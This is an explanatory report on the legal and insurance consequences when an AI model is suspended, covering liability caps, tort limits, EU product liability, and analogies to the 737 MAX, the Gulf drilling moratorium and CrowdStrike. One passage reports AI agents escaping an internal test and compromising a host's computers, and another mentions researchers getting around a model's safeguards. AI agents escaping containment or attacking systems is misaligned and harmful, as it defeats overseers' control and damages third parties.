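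The general law protects the provider even without such a clause. Section 1511 of California's Civil Code excuses performance that the law prevents or delays, even if the contract provides otherwise. A large customer therefore cannot rely on a contract term that promises access regardless of what the government orders. It could probably negotiate a right to a refund, since paying one would not break an export-control order.

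Under the English doctrine of frustration, a contract ends when an unforeseen event makes performance illegal, impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. Courts rarely apply the doctrine to temporary interruptions. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), a council closed the road to a rented warehouse as a precaution because a derelict building opposite was dangerous. Neither the landlord nor the tenant was to blame, and the tenant could not use the warehouse, but the House of Lords held that the tenant still owed rent. The closure was expected to last about 20 months, a sixth of the ten-year lease. A 19-day suspension would take up about 5% of a one-year contract.

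### Prepaid commitments

Many large customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. Under the OpenAI agreement, they generally cannot cancel this commitment or get their fees back. If the agreement ends early, the unpaid part becomes due at once unless the customer ended it for cause. A deployer that had paid $600,000 of a one-year, $1.44 million commitment would then owe $840,000, more than twice what it lost in the suspension.

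Leaving for cause would be hard because the customer would have to show a material breach that OpenAI had failed to correct within 30 days of written notice, and a 19-day suspension would be over by then. Customers may also leave after an update that materially reduces what the service can do, if they decide within five business days. It is unclear whether a suspension counts as an update, or whether a customer who left on this ground would still owe the unpaid part of its commitment.

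Committing to spend money with a provider is safer for the deployer than committing to one model. The customer that owes OpenAI $840,000 can spend it on any OpenAI model still running. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes a tier in which customers instead reserve capacity for one or three months at a fixed price. At launch, the tier covered only Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the developer withdrew that model in the first week, a customer with a three-month reservation could be left paying for capacity it had no use for.

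If someone claims that a service infringes their intellectual property and OpenAI has no practical way to keep it running, OpenAI may end the agreement and refund prepaid amounts for unused services. It promises no such refund to a customer that loses a model for safety reasons, though that customer is in the same position.

### The deployer's own customers

A deployer may owe its customers money while recovering nothing from the developer. Suppose it sells subscriptions worth $400,000 a month and has promised a 25% credit for a serious interruption. The $100,000 it owes in credits raises its loss from $380,000 to $480,000 and reduces its users' losses by $100,000.

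Force majeure may not protect the deployer. The government addressed its order to the developer, and the deployer was free to use another model, so the deployer's customers could argue that it should have had one ready. But switching models may also break a promise to customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer commitments, data-handling restrictions and validation procedures before moving work to a different model. For instance, a hospital that had approved a product after testing it with one model might insist on testing it again.

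Deployers can cap their own liability to customers, but their caps may have exceptions that the AI provider's cap lacks. *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026) describes the customer terms of Linear, a software company whose AI features may rely on other companies' models. Linear's caps do not apply to gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's cap has no such exception. If a deployer bought on Anthropic's terms and sold on terms like Linear's, and a court found the deployer grossly negligent for having no fallback, its customers' claims would be uncapped while its own claim against Anthropic would still be capped.

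### What consumer law adds

In the EU, people who subscribe to a chatbot for private use have stronger rights than businesses do. Under the Digital Content Directive (2019), a digital service must match the contract and what a consumer can reasonably expect. If it does not, and the provider fails to fix it within a reasonable time, the consumer can claim a price reduction for the affected period or, if the fault is more than minor, end the contract. Someone who pays €20 a month and has no service for 19 days of a 30-day month could claim €12.67.

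The reduction would be smaller if only one model became unavailable and the rest of the subscription still worked. The subscriber would also have to show that the missing model was part of what they had bought, which would be easier if the provider had advertised it. When a provider deliberately changes a service in a way that makes it noticeably worse, the consumer can normally cancel within 30 days without charge.

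A provider cannot remove these rights in its terms. ConductAtlas records a clause in which Anthropic denies liability for suspending or discontinuing its services. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI caps its total liability to individual users at the previous 12 months' payments or $100. Neither term would stop an EU consumer from claiming a price reduction. However, the directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law. It also gives no rights to deployers, because they buy as businesses.

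### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

A lawsuit over an ordinary software failure is testing whether a large customer can escape terms like these. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta puts its cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of the net loss Delta claims.

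Delta's contract with CrowdStrike caps liability and excludes indirect losses. Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024 for breach of contract and also brought claims outside contract law, including gross negligence and computer trespass. NBC Philadelphia reported that CrowdStrike argued Delta was trying to get around the contract. CrowdStrike relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, which stops a customer from using tort law to recover a contractual loss.

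On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe accepted part of this argument. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she narrowed the fraud claims and found Delta's objections to the economic loss rule unpersuasive. She wrote that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. But she let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass continue. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update, released it to everyone at once and installed it on Delta's computers although the airline had declined automatic updates.

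Transportation Today and CrowdStrike's lawyer both read the ruling as a sign that the cap will hold, but the judge did not decide this. At this stage, a Georgia court lets a claim continue unless it is certain to fail. Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta may escape the cap if it proves its allegations. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter to 30 April 2026, almost two years after the outage.

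Delta also faces claims from its own customers. A judge in Atlanta let passengers sue the airline over refunds. In January 2026, a federal judge allowed Delta customers to pursue some claims that the court had previously dismissed, according to Caulder (2026). Passengers also sued CrowdStrike directly, but a federal court in Texas dismissed the case because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons.

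The outage cost CrowdStrike a lot, but little of the money seems to have gone to customers as damages. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records related expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025, $117.7 million in the following year and $18.1 million in the next quarter, or about $196 million in total. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects insurance to cover them entirely. Some customers may have recovered more than this suggests. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports an insurer's claim that third parties have fully compensated United Airlines.

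A developer that suspends a model after a careful review would be in a stronger position than CrowdStrike. To prove that the suspension was grossly negligent, a customer would need to show something like the developer acting on an unchecked rumour. The trespass claim would not apply, because a developer that stops answering requests has not entered its customers' computers.

### For and against caps

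Providers limit their liability because one failure can hurt every customer at once. In the 19-day example, the developer earns $2 million a day from 500 deployers, which lose $190 million in total. Compensating them in full would cost the developer 95 days of revenue, on top of the sales it had already lost. If the deployers pay by use, giving them all a 100% credit would cost $22 million.

If such a suspension happened once every ten years, covering a deployer's $380,000 loss would cost an average of $38,000 a year, adding about 2.6% to an annual bill of $1.44 million. That looks manageable, but the developer would have to pay the full $190 million for all 500 deployers at once, or persuade an insurer to do so. Caps help by limiting what an insurer could owe, although a cap of 12 months' fees would still allow claims of up to $720 million across the 500 deployers.

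Deployers' losses also differ in ways the provider cannot easily see. A firm that would lose $500 a day may pay the same price per token as one that would lose $500,000. If the provider covered both, firms with a good fallback would pay for those without one. A similar concern shaped the decision in *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), where an English mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its crankshaft late. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without it.

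That reasoning is less convincing for AI, because a developer that sells API access knows that customers will build products on it. Most small deployers have little power to negotiate the terms. A limit based on fees also does not depend on how careful the developer was, so a company that rushed out a dangerous model owes no more than one that tested it for months. Deployers usually cannot inspect the model or see the evidence that led to its suspension.

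Deployers can still prepare for a suspension by keeping a fallback model ready. The developer can do more to prevent a suspension and the deployer can do more to limit the resulting losses, which is a reason to divide those losses between them. Under current terms, the deployer bears nearly all of the losses.

The arguments for caps also do not justify letting the developer keep payment for days without service. Refunding the deployer that pays a fixed price would cost the developer $76,000 for the 19 days and would not make the developer responsible for anyone's lost profits.

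## Does the company whose failure prompted the suspension have to pay?

The company usually has to pay only what it has promised its own customers. If a developer rightly suspends a defective model, a deployer with a weak contract might sue the developer in tort for releasing a dangerous product, but most common-law courts would not compensate the deployer for lost profits. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing set aside billions of dollars for airlines, while employees who lost wages had to sue. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court held that BP owed nothing to companies that lost business because the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.

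### Why tort law leaves out lost income

The economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for pure economic loss. Courts worry about how far such claims would spread. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants who had carelessly approved the books of an insolvent company. Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

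Suspending a model could set off a chain of losses. If an online shop's ordering assistant stops working, the shop loses sales, the courier that would have delivered the goods loses fees, and the garage that services the courier's vans loses work. Each could trace its loss back to the developer's mistake. Physical damage has a more natural limit, because a fire, for example, can reach only so many buildings.

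Courts also prefer businesses to divide these risks by contract. A deployer could have bargained for compensation or kept a fallback model, and a tort claim would let it escape terms it had accepted. Together with the worry about unlimited claims, this argument excludes almost everyone. Deployers' users have no contract with the developer, so the contract argument doesn't apply to them, but they may number in the millions, so the worry about unlimited claims does. That worry is weaker for deployers because the developer has a list of them.

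Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but it has a similar limit. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of faulty turbines for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court held that tort law gives no claim when a product damages only itself. Cozen O'Connor's *Economic Loss Regional Update* explains that buyers then have only their contract remedies, even for lost profits. In *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law*, Geistfeld (2016) thinks the decision was wrong but accepts that US law has widely adopted this limit.

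If a defective model running a warehouse wrecks $200,000 of stock, the owner can sue for the damage unless its contract prevents this. If the developer suspends the model an hour earlier, the stock survives but the warehouse stands idle. The owner may then lose just as much in trade but, because of the limit, have no tort claim.

As an exception, a company that carelessly gives someone false information may have to pay for the resulting financial loss if that person reasonably relied on it. A developer that told a hospital its model had passed a safety test, when it had failed, could face a claim even if the model never injured a patient.

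### The EU's new directive

The EU has extended product liability to software, including AI that customers use through the cloud. Under the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a developer counts as a manufacturer and can be liable without being at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

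| Loss | Does the directive compensate it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes, including income lost as a result |
| Damage to property that a person uses at least partly in private life | Yes |
| Destruction or corruption of data not used for work | Yes |
| The defective product itself | No |
| Property used only for work, or data used for work | No |
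| A company's own losses | No |
| Income lost only because a service is unavailable | No |

A freelance translator who loses €3,000 of work during a suspension gets nothing under these rules. If the same model had been running a household robot that broke her wrist, she could claim the €3,000 she lost while recovering. The directive does not affect other national claims, so a French business with no contract with the developer might still have a claim under French law, which allows claims for economic loss more readily.

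Developers cannot limit their liability under the directive by contract, although they do cap their liability to business customers that way. This helps few victims of a suspension, because most have suffered only economic loss, which the directive does not cover.

The directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, so a model is not defective merely because it is unavailable. A user who became clinically ill after losing a companion chatbot might have a recognised injury but would still have to prove that the product was unsafe. However, a suspension can make another product dangerous. According to the directive's introduction, a product that relies on internet access may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. By the same reasoning, a company whose patient monitor stopped giving warnings during a suspension might have to compensate injured patients.

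Courts may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but they may not presume a defect from the recall alone. This gives some protection to a developer that suspends a model before knowing whether anything is wrong.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Fable 5 was released in June, so it falls outside the directive for now. If a developer later modifies a model substantially, the new rules apply because the modified version counts as a new product.

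### What Boeing paid the airlines

The 737 MAX had a new flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people, and US regulators grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. They lifted the order in November 2020, according to Boeing's annual report.

In early January 2020, American Airlines and Aeromexico announced compensation agreements with Boeing. Fortune (2020) reported that Boeing had already taken a $5.6 billion charge in July 2019 to cover airlines' losses. Later in January, Boeing added $2.6 billion and put the total cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, according to a second Fortune report (2020).

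Aviation Week breaks the total down into $8.3 billion in compensation for customers after insurance, $6.3 billion in extra production costs and an expected $4 billion for halting and gradually restarting production. Compensation for customers made up about 45% of the total. The $8.3 billion is an accounting estimate of what Boeing would give them in cash or other concessions, so the amount they received may differ.

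Boeing probably owed some of this money, because it had contracts to deliver aircraft that it could no longer deliver on time. But it also wanted to keep selling aircraft to the same airlines. It is hard to establish how much each reason mattered, because such settlements are usually confidential.

A shorter grounding in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, shows more clearly how compensation is bargained. Boeing paid Alaska $160 million in cash but compensated United Airlines with credits on future aircraft, according to American Machinist's *Boeing Compensates Airlines for 737 MAX Groundings*. United had 776 Boeing aircraft in service and nearly 500 more on order, so it could use the credits on aircraft it already planned to buy, and Boeing had good reason to keep such a large customer happy.

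Avia Capital Services, a Russian leasing company that had ordered 35 of the aircraft, rejected Boeing's offer as too low and sued in Chicago. AVweb reports that Avia wanted to cancel the order and recover its $35 million deposit. It also claimed $75 million for lost profits and $115 million in compensation, plus punitive damages.

### Employees, passengers and airport businesses

Southwest Airlines pilots lost pay when the MAX was grounded, but their employment contract was with Southwest, not Boeing. Their union, the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, sued Boeing for the lost wages and for its own lost dues. According to the union's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), it had argued that its existing labour agreement did not require pilots to fly the MAX. During negotiations over a new agreement, Boeing allegedly told union leaders that the aircraft was safe and flew like earlier 737s, without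 mentioning MCAS. In 2016 the union agreed that its members would fly it.

This history lets the pilots claim both that Boeing built a bad aircraft and that it misled them. They want the difference between what they earned and what they would have earned if Boeing's statements had been true. Boeing argued that a federal labour law blocked the suit. In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court rejected that argument seven to two and let the claims of 8,000 pilots continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Must Face Southwest Pilot Wage Claims Over Max Grounding* (2025). The US Supreme Court refused to hear Boeing's appeal on 23 February 2026, according to Law360's *The Boeing Company, Petitioner v. Southwest Airline Pilots Association*. Almost seven years after the grounding, the pilots still had to prove their claims.

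Southwest's flight attendants did worse, as a federal judge dismissed their suit in January 2021 (Henn, 2021). Their *Class Action Complaint* sought lost income for about 17,000 people and accused Boeing of hiding the defects from airlines, employees and the public.

Passengers who sued over ticket prices also lost. They argued that they had overpaid for about 200 million tickets because Boeing and Southwest had concealed the danger. A federal appeals court ruled unanimously that they had not plausibly shown any physical or economic injury, according to ch-aviation. Passengers whose flights were cancelled could at least ask their airline for a refund. An airport café that lost trade would have had to bear its own loss, because it had no contract with Boeing or the passengers and Boeing had made it no promises about the aircraft.

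### The Gulf drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest oil spill in US history. BP was the main owner of the well. On 28 May, the government suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells where there had been no accident. Existing wells could keep producing oil. A court blocked the suspension in June, but the government issued a new one in July and lifted it on 12 October. Permit delays held up drilling into 2011.

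In the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), the economist Joseph Mason forecast that the Gulf region would lose $2.1 billion of output, 8,169 jobs and $487 million in wages from a full six-month halt. The actual moratorium was shorter, but the forecast leaves out the later permit delays.

BP gave $100 million to a charitable fund for rig workers. It called this a voluntary donation and a gesture of good will, which avoided admitting that it owed the money. The White House press secretary, however, had said that BP should pay the workers' lost wages because its accident had caused the moratorium.

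The charity running the fund expected up to 9,000 applications for grants of $3,000 to $30,000. With nine days left to apply, it had received 356, according to Claims Journal (2010). Even if every applicant had received the maximum, the grants would have used less than 11% of the money. Many employers had kept their rig workers on, so those companies, rather than the workers, bore much of the loss. The charity planned a second round for people whose work supported the rigs, such as crews on supply boats.

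Companies had no such fund and sued BP. One of them, Black Elk Energy, said it had to pay its share of the daily rent on a rig that could not drill, much as a deployer might have to pay for reserved capacity on a suspended model. Seahawk Drilling went bankrupt and claimed $174.8 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Drillers Fail in Deepwater Horizon Claims* (2016), though it also blamed investors for avoiding offshore drilling. The moratorium applied to water deeper than 500 feet, but another claimant, the salvage and diving company Bisso Marine, usually worked at 300 feet or less.

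These companies had an unusually helpful statute in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which relaxes the economic loss rule. Under the Act, a fisherman can recover income lost because of damaged fisheries even though he does not own the fish. The spill must have harmed property or natural resources, and that harm must have caused the lost income.

Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed the companies' claims against BP over the moratorium (*Order & Reasons*, 2016). He had no doubt that the government would not have imposed the moratorium without BP's spill. But he reasoned that its purpose was to prevent spills at other wells, so the companies' losses resulted from the feared accidents there rather than from BP's spill. Lawyers for the companies said the ruling would affect thousands of similar claims worth billions of dollars, according to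 the Daily Herald. The spill had by then cost BP $55.5 billion (Insurance Journal, 2016).

The result might have been different if the government had stopped work to deal with the spill itself. After an earlier spill, the Coast Guard closed part of a river for the clean-up, and a court let a concrete plant pursue its claim for lost business. In another case, the government shut an undamaged oil platform while investigating a spill from a passing vessel, and the platform's owner recovered lost profits from the vessel's owner.

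Kanner (2018), in *More Than Seals and Sea Otters*, argues that the Oil Pollution Act should have covered the moratorium losses. The companies claiming those losses had told Judge Barbier that a moratorium was foreseeable, since the government had imposed some kind of drilling ban every year from 1982 to 2008. He replied that they could find no case from those years in which a private company had paid for one.

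### The argument against making BP pay

Judge Barbier cited the economist Steven Shavell, who had made a broader case against liability. In *Should BP Be Liable for Economic Losses Due to the Moratorium* (2011), Shavell imagines an accident at one well that causes $100 million of direct harm and reveals a danger at a second well. The government halts drilling at the second well until the company there makes it safer. The table shows a worthwhile halt and a misguided one.

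| | Worthwhile halt | Misguided halt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected harm prevented at the second well | $20 million | $10 million |
| Lost profits and wages | $3 million | $20 million |
| Safety equipment | $2 million | $5 million |
| Net effect of the halt | $15 million gain | $15 million loss |
| Direct harm adjusted for the halt | $85 million | $115 million |

When the halt is worthwhile, the accident has done some good by exposing an unknown danger. Society is $85 million worse off on balance, so damages of $100 million are already too high. Adding the $3 million of lost profits and wages would make them more excessive and might discourage useful drilling.

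Shavell supports this with the example of a company that discovers the danger by drilling a test well, without spilling any oil. If the company had to pay for the moratorium that followed, it might choose not to drill the well.

He also opposes liability when the halt is misguided, but for a different reason. If BP compensated the businesses that a moratorium hurt, they would complain less, and the government might impose moratoriums too readily. This part of the argument is weaker because it depends on a guess about politics. Uncompensated businesses may also pressure a government into abandoning a needed halt. Gulf businesses sued and got the first moratorium blocked within four weeks.

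Shavell's reasoning does not apply to the 737 MAX. The wells that the government shut down would have been just as risky if BP had been careful, though nobody would have known about the risk. Boeing created the danger that led to the grounding, and a sound design would have prevented the airlines' losses. Making Boeing pay therefore gives it a reason to design the next aircraft better.

Even so, the airlines' lost profits would overstate society's loss from the grounding. As Shavell notes, one company's lost sale may be another's gain. A passenger who could not fly on a MAX may have bought a ticket from a rival. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites a survey that found victims received only 46 cents of each dollar US defendants paid.

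### One model or a whole class

If a developer suspends one model because of a defect, the case resembles the 737 MAX, because the developer created the danger and the businesses that suffer most are its own customers. But few deployers have United's bargaining power. In the 19-day example, each of the 500 deployers provides on average 0.2% of the developer's revenue, so losing any one of them would do the developer little harm. A bank or cloud company that buys much more might negotiate credits as United did.

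Deployers can often change supplier in days or weeks, while an airline may wait years for aircraft from another manufacturer. So a developer that feared losing many customers at once might offer compensation it did not owe. Anthropic reportedly responded to the withdrawal of Fable 5 by offering a partial refund to some recent subscribers. This suggests that the pressure to compensate customers was weak in that case, perhaps because most of them could use its other models.

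A halt to a whole class of models would look more like the Gulf moratorium. Perez describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and 700 of them compromised the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose the government had responded by suspending every developer's agents. Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI for the attack on its systems. A business that relied on Google's agents would have had no contract with OpenAI and no damage to its property, which would have put it in a position like that of an idle rig's owner. Its claim would also have been weaker than those of the Gulf companies, because Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Oil Pollution Act for AI.

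The June suspension closely resembles Shavell's test well. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards without harming anyone, and Anthropic said that other companies' models could do the same things. If the government had suspended all those models, a rule that made Amazon or Anthropic pay for the whole suspension would have discouraged companies from looking for or reporting such flaws.

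A suspension that affects many products may still be one company's fault. Suppose 40 companies build products on one developer's model, and the developer skipped basic safety tests. Careful testing by that developer would have prevented the suspension of all 40 products, even though the suspension might look like an industry-wide halt. The case for making the developer pay would be as strong as the case against Boeing. Yet the 40 companies could recover only what their contracts allowed, and their customers would usually have no claim against the developer.

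## Does insurance replace the lost income?

Most deployers that cannot recover their losses from the developer would probably recover nothing from their own insurers either. Business-interruption insurance replaces income lost while a business cannot operate normally, and many cyber policies, which cover hacking and computer failures, extend it to breakdowns at a supplier. But these policies are meant for accidents and attacks, not for a developer's deliberate decision to switch off a working model. Several insurers also exclude shutdowns that a government orders.

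### How a claim works

The business must show that an event named in the policy, known as the trigger, interrupted its work. The interruption must also outlast a waiting period. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer, set the waiting period at eight hours in a policy for Barton-upon-Humber Town Council in England. Tokio Marine HCC (2026) never pays for losses during the waiting period. Under Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), a US policy form, the business bears the larger of its loss during the waiting period and a fixed sum called the retention.

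The insurer then pays for losses during an indemnity period, which lasts up to 180 days in Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* and up to 365 days in the Coalition policy. Coalition also stops paying once the business could have recovered by acting diligently. A deployer that could have moved to another model in three days, but waited 19 days for the original, might be paid for only three days of losses.

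The loss is the profit the business would have made plus the normal costs it still has to pay, such as wages and rent. Beazley starts with the sales the business lost and did not make up later, then subtracts the costs that stopped along with those sales. Suppose a deployer loses $26,000 of sales a day but saves $4,000 in model fees and $2,000 in other costs. Its loss is $20,000 a day, which might consist of $8,000 in profit and $12,000 in wages and rent.

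Insurers also pay for reasonable spending that keeps the business going, such as the cost of a substitute. Tokio Marine HCC limits this to the income the spending saves, so a deployer that spent $60,000 on another model and saved $40,000 of income could claim only $40,000. Refunds to customers are harder to claim. Beazley excludes losses that arise from liability to third parties, so a deployer that owed its subscribers $100,000 in credits would probably bear that cost itself.

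A limit is the most an insurer will pay, and a sublimit is a lower limit for one kind of loss. The table applies Hiscox's method to the deployer that loses $20,000 a day for 19 days, or $380,000. It assumes a retention of $10,000 and an eight-hour waiting period, during which the deployer loses $6,667. The deployer bears the larger of these two amounts.

| Cover for the suspension | Insurer pays | Deployer bears |
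|---|---:|---:|
| $1 million limit | $370,000 | $10,000 |
| $250,000 limit | $250,000 | $130,000 |
| $100,000 sublimit for supplier failures | $100,000 | $280,000 |
| None | $0 | $380,000 |

These figures exclude the premium. The town council paid £177 before tax for a policy with a £250,000 limit. A council earns little from trade, so a deployer should expect to pay much more.

### What triggers a payment

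Traditional business-interruption cover is an addition to property insurance, according to PLUS (2024), a professional body for liability insurers. It pays when physical damage, such as a fire, stops the business from working, but a suspension damages no property. Clyde & Co, a law firm, notes that insurers have no uniform approach to computer failures under broad property policies and that North American courts have rarely ruled on them. Coverage for corrupted data or ruined machines is therefore open to argument, but a suspended model is still intact on the developer's computers.

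Property policies often also cover income lost because of a civil authority's order, such as a police cordon. The standard US clause applies when an authority bars access to the insured premises because of damage to other property nearby. A government order requiring a developer to withdraw a model does not bar access to the deployer's premises, so the clause would not apply.

Dependent business interruption insurance, which covers income lost because a supplier stopped working, comes closest to what a deployer needs. However, Beazley requires an "unintentional and unplanned interruption" of the supplier's computers, and Hiscox uses almost the same words. A suspension may not qualify because the developer intends it, even though it surprises the deployer. The deployer could argue that only its own intentions matter, but the words more naturally refer to those of the company running the computers.

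Tokio Marine HCC covers the "suspension" of a supplier's service, but only if an attack, accidental damage or "administrative or operational mistakes" by the supplier caused it. A deployer might therefore recover lost income if the developer's staff switched off the wrong model, but its claim would be much weaker if they suspended a model deliberately, on sensible evidence that later proved false.

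The Coalition policy gives the deployer the best chance of recovering lost income. It covers disruptions that are "unintentional, unplanned, or unexpected", including disruptions to computers that a supplier runs for the insured. A suspension can be intentional and still be unexpected. But the deployer would also have to avoid three exclusions. The first is for a supplier's outage that "extends beyond the services being provided to you", which might rule out any suspension that also affects other customers. The second is for design failures in other companies' software. The third is for interruptions at third parties, including providers of server services, with an exception only for security failures.

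A deployer's users may have a slightly different argument for coverage. Suppose a law firm's research tool stops working because the model behind it has been suspended. Beazley requires a contract with the supplier that failed, and the firm has none with the model's developer. The firm could instead argue that the supplier that failed is the company that sold it the tool, and that this company did not intend the interruption. The insurer could reply that the toolmaker's own computers were working normally.

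Beazley and Hiscox both exclude interruptions of other companies' computers from their cover for failures of the deployer's own system, so that cover would not replace income lost when an AI system on another company's computers is suspended. Some insurers pay when a business switches off its own system as a precaution. Tokio Marine HCC covers a shutdown that an executive reasonably believes is necessary to limit the economic impact of a security breach. Hiscox and Coalition pay only if they consented to the shutdown beforehand. None of these policies would pay a deployer that stopped using a recruitment tool because it seemed to discriminate, since there was no security breach.

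Insurers have a good reason to pay for these voluntary shutdowns. If a hospital disconnects its network to stop an attack from spreading, its insurer may avoid a much larger claim. A deployer's insurer has less to gain when a developer suspends an AI system as a precaution, because it may not insure the people the suspension protects.

### Exclusions for government action

Even a policy with a broad trigger may not pay if the government ordered the suspension. Tokio Marine HCC excludes losses when the insured's business stops because of "a shutdown by order of any public authority for whatever reason". It also excludes losses that involve a government or regulator enforcing any law. Coalition excludes losses from any court order or demand "requiring the shutdown of systems or services". Hiscox excludes loss of use of computer systems "due to any action by a governmental authority or entity",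 and its definition of those systems includes ones that a cloud provider runs for the insured.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would probably have fallen under these exclusions. Four days after the order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. An American customer could have argued to its insurer that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers. That argument would have been weak against Hiscox, whose exclusion applies to any loss "arising out of" the government's action, because Anthropic would not have withdrawn the models without the order.

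An insurer can thus reject claims if the developer suspended the system on its own, because the interruption was intentional. It can also reject them if the government ordered the suspension, because an exclusion probably applies.

### Closures during COVID-19

The Covid-19 pandemic tested on a large scale whether insurers must pay for precautionary closures. Governments shut restaurants, theatres and gyms to prevent infections, including many where nobody was known to have been infected, and the owners claimed the lost income from their insurers.

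In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. Many had policies that covered losses from disease or official restrictions even without property damage. One clause covered "inability to use the insured premises due to restrictions imposed by a public authority" after an outbreak. Insurers argued that the pandemic would have kept customers away even if the premises had stayed open. In its particulars of claim, the FCA replied that the right comparison was with a world without COVID-19 or the government's response to it.

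The UK Supreme Court largely agreed in *FCA v Arch* (2021). It held that insurers could not reduce payments because of other effects of the same pandemic. It treated every case of the disease as an equal cause of the national restrictions, so a policy that covered outbreaks within 25 miles could pay for a nationwide closure. A clear and mandatory government instruction could also count as a restriction before it had legal force. The ruling potentially affected about 370,000 policyholders.

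Most American businesses that sued their insurers over pandemic closures lost, because their policies required physical loss or damage. Jump Buffalo Grove, which ran a trampoline park in Illinois, argued in its *Complaint* against Cincinnati Insurance that its policy covered all risks and had no exclusion for viruses. But in *Sandy Point Dental v Cincinnati Insurance* (2021), another Illinois case against the same insurer, a federal appeals court held that losing the use of a property didn't qualify unless the property was physically altered. The highest courts of New York and California also ruled for insurers in 2024. North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed that December, holding that restaurants had suffered a physical loss when government orders stopped them from using their dining rooms.

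These rulings would rarely help a deployer directly, because a deployer that loses a remote service can still use its premises. The British decision would matter more if insurers began to cover official suspensions of AI models. An insurer could not then reduce its payment by arguing that news of the danger would have driven customers away anyway. A firm request from a ministry might also count as an order, which could help deployers claim under such cover but could also let insurers apply an exclusion for government orders.

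### What insurers paid for the CrowdStrike outage

Insurance may cover only a small share of losses even when an interruption is plainly accidental, as it was with CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of this, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by financial companies at $1.15 billion and airlines at $860 million, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

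Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) attributes the low insured share to large retentions and to policy limits that were small compared with the losses. Average losses ranged from $6 million per manufacturer to $143 million per airline. Delta puts its loss at several times the airline average.

All these figures come from models that analysts ran within days of the outage, and Parametrix works in insurance. But Gorelick (2024) reported that CyberCube, which models cyber losses, and the broker Guy Carpenter also expected the vast majority of the damage to go uninsured. CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

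If insurers covered the same share of losses in the 19-day example as in the CrowdStrike outage, they would pay between $19 million and $38 million of the deployers' $190 million. That estimate is probably too high. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so claims from it could meet a requirement that the interruption be unintentional, but a deliberate suspension would fail that requirement.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

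According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers until recently covered many AI risks because their policies did not mention AI. In 2026, new standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for US insurers, made it easy for insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* says insurers are excluding it because they have almost no record of past losses to set prices from. Agent Liability EU, a website on AI insurance, describes a narrower form that removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

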